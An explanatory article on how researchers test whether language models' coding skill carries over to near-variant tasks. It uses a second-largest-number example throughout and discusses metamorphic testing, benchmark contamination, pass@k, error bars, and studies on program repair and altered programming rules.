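# How language-model coding help carries over to slightly different problems, and how this is tested

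## What it means for coding help to carry over

Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and produce new text in answer to a prompt. Much of the training text is source code, so the models can also write functions, fix bugs and, when they run as coding agents, edit whole software projects over many steps. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that are marked automatically. A model that scores well may have a method that works across a family of tasks, or it may have seen these very tasks in training and reproduce solutions that fail once a detail changes. Similarly, a developer who trains a model out of one kind of mistake may have removed the mistake in general, or only in the training cases.

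Researchers study both questions with near variants, which are coding tasks that differ from a known task in one or a few controlled ways. The example used below is the task of returning the second-largest number in a list, counting repeated values separately. The familiar Python solution sorts the list from smallest to largest and takes the second item from the end, `sorted(xs)[-2]`. For the list [4, 9, 7, 1], sorting gives [1, 4, 7, 9] and the code returns 7.

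### How a model learns to code

Developers train a coding model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, continued training a general model on trillions of tokens, including code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, the main public host of software projects. Any collection of that size very probably contains many examples of a task as common as finding the second-largest number, along with solutions.

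The next stage is fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on chosen examples. Qwen Team's examples included records of coding agents at work, which it had checked by running them. The team also had an agent play the user, run the proposed code and filter out answers that did not work.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a coding task, and software runs each attempt against unit tests, which call the code on a given input and check the result against the correct one. Training then makes attempts like those that passed more likely. Two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if they solve different tasks. For example, if none of the lists used in the tests contains a repeated value, the reward can't distinguish `sorted(xs)[-2]` from `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes repeats before sorting.

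### Hidden tests and pass@k

Benchmarks also rely on unit tests, which the model does not get to see. Comparing the model's code with a reference solution works badly, though it would be simpler. The line `sorted(xs)[-1]` differs from the familiar solution by only one character, but it returns the largest number instead of the second largest. A loop that keeps the two largest values so far is correct, even though it shares almost no text with the familiar solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. They found that programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher on a standard measure of textual similarity than programs that behaved identically. The researchers therefore counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

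The HumanEval benchmark has 164 Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. The tasks were written by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces alone. A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data. Researchers can search for this overlap if developers publish the data. Writing new tasks only postpones the problem, since a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models.

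A model that gets the same prompt twice may write two different programs, so the score has to allow for chance. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all tests. Chen and colleagues estimated it by drawing n samples for a task, counting the c correct ones and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples, picked at random from the n, are all failures. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to the second-largest task and three of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 92%. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 83%, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased.

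Whether a model appears to handle a near variant can depend on the choice of k in pass@k. If a model repeats the old solution in nine of ten samples and adapts it correctly in the other, its pass@1 on the variant is 10% and its pass@10 is 100%. The pass@10 score shows that the model can produce a correct program, but a user who takes only one sample would usually get a wrong one.

The number and choice of tests matter just as much. If the task changes to finding the second-largest distinct value, the old code still passes every test whose list has no repeats. HumanEval+ extends HumanEval with about 764 more tests per problem to catch wrong programs that pass the original tests, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

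### Five variants of one task

Some alterations leave the old solution correct, and these are answer-preserving changes. After an answer-changing change, the old solution is wrong or too slow.

| Change | What happens to `sorted(xs)[-2]` | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording: "from a list of weights, give the second-heaviest, counting equal weights separately" | Still correct | Answer-preserving |
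| Renaming: the function `second_largest(numbers)` becomes `pick(items)` | Still correct, under the new names | Answer-preserving |
| Distinct values: "return the second-largest distinct value" | Wrong: [5, 5, 3] gives 5, and the right answer is 3 | Answer-changing |
| Stream: the numbers arrive one by one, too many to store or sort | Runs out of memory or time | Answer-changing |
| Changed sort function: `sorted` now puts the largest number first | Wrong: [4, 9, 7, 1] gives 4, and the right answer is 7 | Answer-changing |

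Rewording a task can easily change it by accident. For example, "Return the runner-up's score" does not specify what to return when two players tie for first place. To prevent such changes, *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) requires that a rewording keep the quantities and assumptions a solver needs, neither drop nor add constraints, keep the same set of correct answers in the same format, and not give away results that the solver should work out. Renaming can cause a smaller problem. *Test of Time* (2025) gives examples in which "array" becomes "list", variables get new names and round brackets in a bracket-matching problem become square ones. The old method still works after all of these changes, but a stored program that looks for round brackets would need its symbols swapped.

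Asking for distinct values adds one word to the task, a smaller change than most rewordings make, but the old code fails. The difference in wording between two tasks is thus a poor guide to the difference between their solutions. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore start from the solution. They change one element of its logic, keep most of the remaining structure, and then generate a task description to match.

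For the stream, the old approach is correct but impractical. A working program uses a different algorithm, which reads each number once and keeps only the two largest so far. *AlgoBench* (2026), a benchmark of altered problems, grades each problem by how much the new algorithm differs from the old one. The pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell most where that difference was large.

With the changed sort function, the wording of the task stays the same but the underlying software differs. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, built 140 artificial changes to Python functions, such as a `max` that returns the largest value together with its position. Tests can miss this kind of error too. The old code would pass a test on [4, 9, 7], because the middle value of three sorted numbers is second from either end.

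### The variant gap and the need for a difficulty control

The variant gap is the pass rate on original tasks minus the pass rate on their near variants. A model that solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of their variants has a gap of 20 points. Because the gap is an average, it can be zero even when a model fails badly on some kinds of variant. In *AlgoBench*, GPT-4o showed no overall drop because better results on variants with the same or a similar algorithm offset its failures on variants with a distant algorithm.

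A gap of 20 points may arise because the variants are less familiar to the model or because they are harder. Asking for distinct values adds a step that some solvers will get wrong whether or not they have seen the original. Even renaming `second_largest` to `pick` can make a problem harder, because it removes a hint.

To check whether rewriting a task changed its difficulty, Zhang and colleagues had four experienced programmers, who did not know how the models had done, compare each rewritten task with its original. The programmers judged 91% of the rewrites equally hard on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks, and 79% on BigCodeBench, a more demanding set of 1,140. The rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier. This is reassuring, but tasks that are equally hard for programmers may not be equally hard for models. Zhang and colleagues also caution that when a model answers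 a rewritten task with something close to the old solution, it has failed to adapt, but this does not establish that the old task was in its training data.

The other remedy uses fresh tasks, which people created after the model's training data was collected or after its release. The researcher alters the fresh tasks in the same way as the old ones and compares the two gaps. With invented numbers:

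| | Original | Altered | Variant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Fresh tasks | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

The model cannot have memorised the fresh tasks, so the 5-point drop on them estimates how much harder the alteration makes a task. Subtracting it from the 20-point drop leaves 15 points to attribute to familiarity. This comparison, called a difficulty control, separates the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to whole software projects, where disguising the code lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 11.2 points on old tasks but did not lower it on 110 newer ones.

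The subtraction is valid only if the alterations make both sets harder by the same amount, which even identical alterations may not do. Suppose a change makes a model fail a quarter of the tasks it could solve before. An old set at 80% then drops by 20 points and a fresh set at 40% drops by 10. The 10-point difference looks like an effect of familiarity, but it comes from the different starting pass rates. So the two sets should start from similar pass rates, or the researcher should also report the proportional loss. Freshness is also a matter of degree, because a newly written task can have a well-known solution, as with finding the second-largest number in a list.

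### How many tasks it takes

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of those it could have contained, so its pass rate has sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a pass rate p on n independent tasks with one attempt each. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 100 tasks and a 70% pass rate, the interval is about ±9 percentage points.

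The difficulty control combines four pass rates, and the error in each adds to the error in the result. If each of the four sets in the invented example held 100 unrelated tasks, the 15-point estimate would have a margin of error of about ±18 points, which is compatible with familiarity having no effect. The margin can be reduced if each variant is matched to a known original, because the researcher can then compare scores task by task. Miller's formula for paired scores subtracts the part of the error that the two scores share. If scores on originals and variants correlate at 0.5, the margin shrinks to about ±13 points, slightly less than the 15-point estimate. Taking several samples per task also reduces the error, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly across the tasks, four samples per task halve the variance, and no number of samples can remove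 more than two thirds of it.

Many variants of a few tasks give a much less precise score than the same number of separate tasks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. A model that solves one version of a template will solve most of the others, so ten rewordings of the second-largest task carry little more information than one. In Qiu's data, tasks from the same software project resemble each other far less than variants of a template do, but the spread of scores still grew when a few projects supplied all the tasks.

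Even ±9 points may be too narrow, because HumanEval has only 164 tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that standard error bars like these are usually much too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks.

### Three questions about a fix

A targeted fix is training or editing meant to remove one identified coding failure. Suppose a model keeps answering 5 when asked for the second-largest distinct value in [5, 5, 3], and its developer fine-tunes it on 200 tasks about distinct values. The fix has failed if the model still gets those tasks wrong, but even if it passes them, it may only have memorized the answers.

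A fix transfers if it improves performance on cases of the failure that were not used to train it. The developer could test this by asking for the third-largest distinct value, or the second-lowest distinct price in a table, provided the training set contained no problems like these.

Side effects are changes in performance on tasks that the fix was not meant to touch. Performance is most likely to drop on the original task. A model that has learned to remove repeats everywhere now returns 3 for [5, 5, 3] when the right answer is 5. The fix has carried over too far, and the developer will notice only if the test set includes tasks where repeats count. Someone has to decide in advance which tasks are part of the failure and which are unrelated.

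Chhetri and colleagues built these distinctions into their benchmark of changed functions. They used 469 cases only to apply the edit, 647 unseen problems that call for the changed function to measure transfer, and 924 problems with unchanged functions to measure side effects. They also separated programs that pass by using the changed function correctly from programs that pass without doing so. After a change to `sorted`, for example, a model can write a loop that passes every test without sorting anything. The loop may suit the user well, but it is no evidence that the model has learned the new behaviour of `sorted`. Chhetri and colleagues count a problem as a workaround when none of the passing programs uses the changed function correctly.

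Sampling error also limits these tests, especially for side effects, which may be small and spread over many kinds of task. On 100 tasks with a pass rate near 70%, the margin on a before-and-after comparison is about ±6 points even when the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8. If a fix lowered the model's pass rate on all other tasks by 3 points, the drop would usually go unnoticed in a test of that size.

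## Tests that change the wording or the names but not the answer

Rewording a programming task or renaming the variables in a program does not change the right answer, and a tester can know this without knowing the answer itself. Metamorphic testing relies on this. The tester makes such changes to inputs, runs the software on both versions of each, and counts how often the outcome differs. The count includes both losses and gains, which offset each other in the variant gap. With a coding model, the tester can usually reuse the original unit tests, so an existing benchmark yields many near variants with little extra work.

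The simplest changes affect the task description: a paraphrase rewrites whole sentences, and synonym replacement swaps single words. Other changes affect code in the prompt, by renaming variables or restructuring loops and conditions. Researchers often use these in program repair, where the model receives a faulty function and has to fix it. The function below should return the second-largest number in a list, but it has a bug:

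```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    best = second = float("-inf")
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
        elif n > second:
            second = n
    return second
```

When a new largest number arrives, the function forgets the old one. For [4, 7, 9] it returns minus infinity instead of 7. The fix is to replace `best = n` with `second, best = best, n`. Here is the same function, with the same bug, after several answer-preserving changes:

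```python
def second_largest(items):
    top = second = float("-inf")
    for n in items:
        if top < n:
            top = n
        else:
            if n > second:
                second = n
    return second
```

The rewritten function changes two names, swaps the sides of one comparison, and replaces the `elif` with an `if` inside an `else`. It returns the same result as the original for every list. The old fix still works if `best` is changed to `top`, but a model that reproduces the original line from memory produces a program that crashes, because `best` no longer has a value.

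### An early version from 2022

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied more than 30 kinds of change to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The models it tested are now outdated, but their failures illustrate the problem. InCoder-6B correctly wrote a function that checks whether all numbers in a list are different, but when given a paraphrase of the description, it wrote one that returned the opposite result. CodeGen-16B correctly wrote a function to remove the lowercase letters from a text when the function's name was `remove_lowercase`, but when the name was `removeLowercase`, it wrote one that converted the whole text to lowercase.

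Wang and colleagues made five random versions of each change and counted a task as solved only if the model solved every version of every change in a category. Under this rule, CodeGen-16B's score on HumanEval fell from 30.5% to 12.8% when the changes affected the description. For changes to code structure, the prompt also contained the first half of a correct solution, and the score fell from 54.9% to 15.9% on HumanEval and from 57.1% to 3.8% on MBPP.

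These drops are large partly because the rule is strict. Ten kinds of change to the description, with five versions each, produce up to 50 prompts per task. If each prompt had an independent 2% chance of making the model fail, the model would solve all 50 only 36% of the time. ReCode's scores measure how often at least one of many harmless changes breaks a solution, so they aren't comparable with the average drops in later studies.

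Five people compared the original prompts with the altered ones, and a majority judged the meaning to be exactly the same in 90% of the pairs. In the rest, some of the drop in performance may come from a changed or garbled task. For example, in a request to find words in a "string", the programmer's term for a piece of text, an automatic synonym replacement changed "string" to "chain".

### Replacing a few words

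Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, tested a much milder change on GPT-4o. They took 750 practice problems from the programming site LeetCode that the model had already solved. GPT-4o then picked the key words in each description and replaced up to three of them with synonyms. In a problem about the number of ways people can wear different hats, "hats" became "headwear", "people" became "individuals" and "ways" became "methods". The model solved 93% of the problems with one word replaced, 90.9% with two and 90.7% with three.

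The drop is weak evidence for Jo and colleagues' conclusion that the model relies on memory rather than reasoning. The original score is 100% only because they selected tasks that the model had solved. A model that solves each of these tasks nine times in ten would score about 90% on a second attempt at the unchanged prompts, but they don't report one. The pattern of the results also fits chance variation. With three words replaced instead of one, the model failed only 14 more of the 750 tasks. It solved 92% of tasks with a rarer synonym and 95% with a more common one, and this gap should be much larger if familiar wording matters a great deal.

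### Rewriting real bugs

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer result, based on repeated attempts. The researchers tested seven models on bugs from Defects4J, a collection of 854 real bugs in Java projects. Defects4J is old and popular enough that its bugs and their fixes are probably in many models' training data. The researchers used only bugs with a fix inside a single function. They rewrote each faulty function with up to nine kinds of change, including new names, `while` loops in place of `for` loops, swapped comparisons and nested conditions like the one in the example above.

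Each model received ten prompts for the original bug and ten for the rewritten one. Each prompt contained the faulty function, its documentation, a failing test and that test's error trace. A prompt counted as a success if at least one proposed fix passed the project's tests. The commercial models proposed five fixes per prompt and the open models proposed one, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable. The table gives the average success rates on bugs that a model fixed at least once in their original form.

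| Model | Bugs | Original | Rewritten | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 |

All seven drops are statistically significant, but the selection of bugs inflates them. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of fixing a certain bug at each prompt. The comparison includes the bug only if at least one of the ten original prompts succeeds, so included bugs of this kind have an average original score of 12.5%. Ten new prompts on the same code would average 5%, a drop of 7.5 points without any rewriting. This effect could account for StarCoder2's whole drop. But the expected distortion can't exceed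 ten points, so it doesn't explain all of Llama's drop, and it is close to zero for bugs that a model fixes reliably. Some individual results are also far too large to be chance. For example, Claude fixed one bug in the Jsoup library at all ten original prompts and at none of the ten rewritten ones.

To test whether the drops had to do with familiarity, De Koning and colleagues also rewrote bugs from GitBug-Java, a collection from January to October 2023. On these, Claude's score rose by 0.3 points and GPT-4o's by 1.8, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 8.7, a drop that was not statistically significant. As a difficulty control, this suggests that the rewriting itself did not make bugs much harder for the two stronger models. But Claude had fixed only 37 of these bugs and GPT-4o only 17. A single bug on which GPT-4o fell from 90% to 50% moves its average by more than two points. The bugs are also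 not truly new to these models, since their training data runs to about October or November 2023.

The study's other evidence on familiarity comes from the models' predictions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the negative logarithm of the actual token's probability measures how surprising that token is. A token with probability 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 scores about 4.6. The average of these scores over a file is its negative log-likelihood, and a low value suggests that the model may have seen the file in training. De Koning and colleagues could calculate it only for the four open models, because the makers of the others don't provide the necessary probabilities.

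De Koning and colleagues split each model's bugs by how surprising the original files were to the model. Within the less surprising half, more familiar files tended to show larger drops in score. The rank correlations were 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma and 0.40 for StarCoder2, though the StarCoder2 result is based on too few bugs to be significant. We would expect this pattern if the models had memorised some fixes, but the correlations are modest. Very conventional code also counts as unsurprising, whether or not the model has seen it. And if models do better on familiar files before the changes, their scores on those files have further to fall. For three of the four models, drops also grew again among the most surprising files, where memory is an unlikely explanation. De Koning and colleagues attribute this to general instability on unfamiliar code.

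Results also depended on the kind of rewriting. Nested conditions had the clearest effect on Claude and GPT-4o. Changing names alone rarely hurt any model except Gemma, but it made results worse when combined with structural changes.

### A different verdict on the same bugs

Another 2026 study, *Learned or Memorized?* by Djiré, Barr and colleagues, came to a more favourable view of Defects4J. It tested eight open coding models on 19 benchmarks, which covered writing code and tests, fixing bugs, finding security weaknesses and summarising code. Its starting hypothesis is that a model that has memorised a solution should do well until the prompt differs too much from the stored version and then fail abruptly, whereas a model with a general method should get worse gradually.

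They therefore altered each input in five steps of increasing strength. For task descriptions, a paraphrasing model produced versions further and further from the original. For code, they gave random names to more and more variables. At each step they collected three answers and scored them by edit distance, which measures how many edits would turn an answer into a reference answer. A task's sensitivity is the largest fall in score from one step to the next. With invented scores for the original and the five altered versions:

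- 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.42, 0.41, 0.40 has a sensitivity of 0.44.
- 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 has a sensitivity of 0.10.

Both models lose the same amount overall, but the hypothesis treats only the first as a likely case of memorisation.

Sensitivity on Defects4J was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that models may have learned to fix such bugs in general. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other.

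The most important difference between the studies is how they changed the code. Djiré and colleagues only renamed variables, which De Koning and colleagues found rarely lowers repair rates on its own. A model could therefore get a low sensitivity score on Defects4J and still fail to fix many of the same bugs once the structure of the code changes.

The scoring also differs. Edit distance is a poor substitute for running tests, for the same reasons that HumanEval uses tests instead of textual comparison. It especially understates errors in repair, where the fix may be one line in a long function. In the example above, a fix that uses `best` where it needs `top` is only a few characters away from the correct program, but it crashes. A sharp drop in working fixes may therefore show up as a small change in edit distance.

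Finally, the sensitivity score on Defects4J is low relative to other benchmarks, whose scores may be high for reasons unrelated to memorisation. In repair, the highest scores came from ConDefects, with a median of about 0.7, yet De Koning and colleagues list it among the benchmarks built to avoid leakage. If sensitivity measured memorisation, models would have memorised ConDefects more thoroughly than Defects4J, which has been public since 2014. More likely, the bugs in ConDefects are hard and models understand them poorly. Djiré and colleagues themselves say that high sensitivity can come from a gap in knowledge.

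StarCoder, one of their models, allows a rare check of the method because its makers have described its training data. That data included APPS and CodeContest, two collections of programming problems that were also among the 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity on APPS was about 0.8, far above that of the other models and far above its own values on the other code-writing benchmarks, including CodeContest. The method therefore detected only one of two benchmarks that the model had certainly seen, so a low value does not rule out exposure. Djiré and colleagues suggest a reason that could also apply to Defects4J: if the training data contains very many copies of an item, the model may learn to tolerate small changes to it without learning anything more general.

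The repair study's evidence of some memorisation in Defects4J therefore still holds after the comparison. The low sensitivity scores mainly show that random variable names have little effect on how these models perform on these bugs.

### Making programs more complicated

Some answer-preserving changes make a program much harder to follow. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, make such changes deliberately with GeneBench, a tool that makes short benchmark programs more like professional code. Its 22 kinds of change include adding nested loops, moving code into separate files, running part of the work in a parallel thread and calling outside libraries. The tool applies these changes over many rounds and keeps the most complex versions that remain at least as readable as typical code from large open-source projects.

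There is good evidence, but not proof, that the changes preserve behaviour. Chen and colleagues designed each one to leave the program's results intact, and GeneBench discards any version that fails the original tests. Those tests run between 93.8% and 99.4% of the lines in the new programs. The new programs also do things that the originals did not. One runs a statistical test on fixed numbers and ignores the result. The function still returns the same value, but the reader has to work out that the extra step is irrelevant.

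The researchers altered 714 Python programs and gave 13 models four kinds of task: predicting a program's input, predicting its output, translating it into Java and repairing it. For the repair task, they put the same bugs in the original and altered versions of each program. Averaged over models and tasks, performance fell by 35.2% of its original level. It fell most on translation, by 60.5%, and least on predicting inputs, by 14.9%. The two models trained to reason at length before answering had the smallest declines. Performance fell by an average of 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.9% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 51.1% for the base version of CodeLlama-13B.

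The most plausible cause of these drops is that the altered programs are harder. Programs from one benchmark grew from an average of 49 tokens to 304, and the programs that models no longer got right had more changes than the rest. When Chen and colleagues made only one change to each program, the models' results stayed almost the same. The drops on GeneBench can't measure memorisation, because the altered programs are both harder and less familiar, and Chen and colleagues don't present the benchmark as such a measure.

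Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on 106,000 altered programs, including other versions of the test programs that behave in exactly the same way. Both models improved somewhat, but even after this training, their performance on the altered programs remained 17% lower on average.

### Inferring memorisation from a drop

GeneBench is an extreme case, but milder changes can also make tasks harder. Human raters gave ReCode's original prompts 0.92 out of 1 for naturalness and the altered ones 0.75 to 0.80, mainly because of typing errors. Random variable names remove hints that would help a human reader too, and renaming things across a whole repository causes the same problem. De Koning and colleagues limited this risk by choosing changes that people had rated as natural in earlier work. They acknowledge that some of the rewritten code may still be unusual compared with the human-written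 programs a model learned from.

The pattern across the tested models also suggests that memory is only part of the explanation. Earlier research cited in the study found that larger models memorise more. If memory were the main cause, the large commercial models should have lost the most, but GPT-4o lost 6% of its original score and Llama 3.1 8B lost 46%. *ASAD* (2026), a paper on automated debugging, cites likelihood measurements in which Defects4J has the highest risk of memorisation of any benchmark examined, but the Llama 3 and Mistral families show much less leakage than older models. Llama 3.1 8B therefore had the largest drop even though its family shows relatively weak signs of memorisation. A small model that is easily confused by unusual code would also show a large drop.

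A stable score is just as ambiguous, because an answer-preserving change by definition leaves the old solution correct. If GPT-4o has memorised a program for the problem about hats, it can reuse that program for the problem about headwear as long as it recognises the task. Rewritten benchmarks therefore give only limited protection against contamination. *CausalRepair* (2026), for example, tests a new repair method on Defects4J-Trans, a rewritten version of Defects4J. The method fixed 289 bugs there, against 200 for the best earlier method and 97 for the underlying model alone. This result makes it less likely that the method depends on recalling exact text. But the original bugs and fixes were public long before the rewritten version, and a model that has memorised the idea of a fix can apply it to the rewritten code.

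Training data may also contain reworded copies of benchmark tasks, so a model could do well on a paraphrased benchmark because of contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports on training the open model Olmo-3-7B with reworded duplicates of some items from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The model scored 16.9 points higher on those items, and 11.4 points higher on other MuSR items, than a model trained without the duplicates. MuSR does not test coding, but the paper also estimates that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are reworded duplicates of any given task in the coding benchmark MBPP.

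A model may have stored a solution without using it. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, cites earlier experiments in which models had memorised test items without this affecting their answers. In such a case, the model's score would not drop on a metamorphic test and would be an accurate measure of ability despite the contamination. A test can separate this case from one in which the model relies on the stored solution only if it includes a change that makes the old solution fail, such as a request for distinct values or a swapped built-in function.

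## Tests that change the problem so that the old solution fails

When a change to a problem makes the old solution wrong, a model's wrong answers can suggest whether it reused that solution. For example, `sorted(xs)[-2]` gives the second-largest element of a list, but not always the second-largest distinct value. For [5, 5, 3], it returns 5 instead of 3. If a model asked for the second-largest distinct value writes a program that also returns 5, the program fails in the same way as the old solution. If the program crashes or returns some other wrong value, the model has made a different mistake.

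A match with the old solution doesn't prove recitation. A model that overlooks the word "distinct" will write the same program whether or not it has memorized the original task. The match is stronger evidence of recitation if models rarely make the same kind of mistake on unfamiliar tasks.

### The same question with different numbers

The simplest change is to replace a number in the question. *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) tested five models, all now outdated, on 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or characters. One template asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from position p to position q, inclusive. Filling in the blanks in 100 different ways gives 100 similar questions. A program written for one pair of numbers is wrong for the others, but changing only those numbers in the program corrects it.

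Each template comes with a correct program that has the same blanks. For p = 1 and q = 8, it amounts to this:

```python
def sum_even(xs):
    return sum(x for x in xs[1:9] if x % 2 == 0)
```

Python leaves out the end of a range, so `xs[1:9]` covers positions 1 to 8. The automatic checker first confirms that the model wrote a valid function with the right name. It then runs fixed tests, such as a list of odd numbers, for which the function must return 0. Finally, it runs the model's function and the correct one on random lists and compares the results.

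The researchers asked each model each question five times, so a template's score is the share of 500 answers that are correct. A model that scores 0.9 may fail one time in ten whatever the numbers are, or it may always succeed with 90 pairs of numbers and never with the other ten. The second pattern suggests that the model lacks a method that works for the whole family of questions. Honarvar and colleagues therefore label a template a "consistent failure" if the model gets at least one answer right but fails at least one question all five times.

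At its default settings, GPT-4 answered 82% of the questions correctly, but 21 of the 60 templates were consistent failures, compared with 50 for the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. In one case, the smaller CodeLlama was correct every time when asked to write a function that adds up the first 51 multiples of a given number. With 56 in place of 51, its function added up only the multiples between 1 and 56. For the number 10, this gives 150 instead of 15,960.

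Five attempts are too few to rule out bad luck on templates that a model often fails. A model that solves each question half the time has a 3% chance of failing a given question five times in a row, but a 96% chance of doing so on at least one of 100 questions. If it solves each question 80% of the time, the chance of at least one such failure in 100 questions drops to about 3%. The label is therefore good evidence of a gap only on templates that the model usually solves.

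Even on templates with scores of at least 0.9, four of the five models tended to fail when a range started at 0 or when its two ends were equal or adjacent. In one such question, the model must return all elements between positions 0 and 1, excluding both, so the right answer is an empty list. Programmers often make mistakes on such cases too. A method that works for small numbers can also fail for large ones. When asked to count the subsets of size 54, GPT-4 wrote a program that lists them all, which takes too much time or memory for larger sets.

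In another failure, close to the example used so far, the smaller CodeLlama had to find the second-largest number within part of a list. Its program used the right steps in the wrong order, sorting the whole list before selecting the part. For positions 0 to 2 of [1, 9, 4, 7], the right answer is 4, but sorting first gives [9, 7, 4, 1], and the program returns 7. Honarvar and colleagues wrote all their questions from scratch and kept them offline before the experiment, so these failures are better evidence of patchy skill than of a memorised solution.

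### New rules for a familiar language

A researcher can also keep the task and change the programming language. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. For example, `sorted(xs, reverse=True)[1]` returns the second-largest number in Python but the largest in ThonPy. The models had to predict the output of ThonPy programs and write ThonPy solutions to HumanEval tasks.

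A model might fail because it has ignored the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues gave models the same explanation of ThonPy with much simpler programs, such as one that looks up a single item in a list. A model that passes this check but does worse on the full tasks understands the rule but does not apply it reliably. Across the study's 11 kinds of task, most of which did not involve code, GPT-4 usually passed such checks but still did worse whenever the usual rules changed.

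The check is useful but limited, because it requires the model to apply the rule only once. A real program may use many positions and ranges, and a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. The lower scores may therefore come from the model occasionally reverting to Python's usual rules, as a person used to Python would also do. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could overcome this habit with enough time.

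A more confusing change swaps the names of existing functions, so that `len` prints a value and `print` returns a length. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 and related models performed poorly when names were swapped. All of these results are now old, but a milder form of the problem still arises whenever a library changes one of its functions.

### Predicting the output of a changed program

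Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, gave ten models a short program and an input and asked for the output. They then repeated the test with a small change to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or 1 with 0. They used only changes that altered the output for the given input. Among these, they chose the one that made the program run most nearly the same lines as before, so that both versions would be about equally hard to follow.

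The study also measures reversion, which is how often a model given the changed program predicts the output of the original. The researchers tested whether reversion depends on familiarity by using two sets of programs. For the first set, GPT-4o wrote 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching. For the second, software randomly assembled 100 programs from basic list operations. These programs are very unlikely to appear in training data. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, along with the reversion rate on the changed common functions.

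| Model | Common, original | Common, changed | Reversion | Random, original | Random, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

The random programs control for difficulty. Changing them made almost no difference to the scores, so the small edits alone did not make a program harder to follow. But the same kinds of edit to common functions lowered GPT-4o's score by 20 points, and most of its errors were reversions. GPT-4o even did worse on the changed common functions than on the changed random programs, although it had done better on the original common functions than on the original random programs. This is strong evidence that familiarity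 caused the errors.

It is less clear whether the models recalled the code of the common functions or assumed that each function did what its name suggests. These functions had descriptive names such as `binary_search`, while the random programs used names such as `f1` and `v2`. Testing the common functions with neutral names would help to separate the two explanations.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, made almost no such errors, but they still appeared to recognise the familiar versions. When the researchers showed o3-mini both versions of a program and asked which one it was more confident about, it chose the original for 97% of the common functions and 51% of the random programs.

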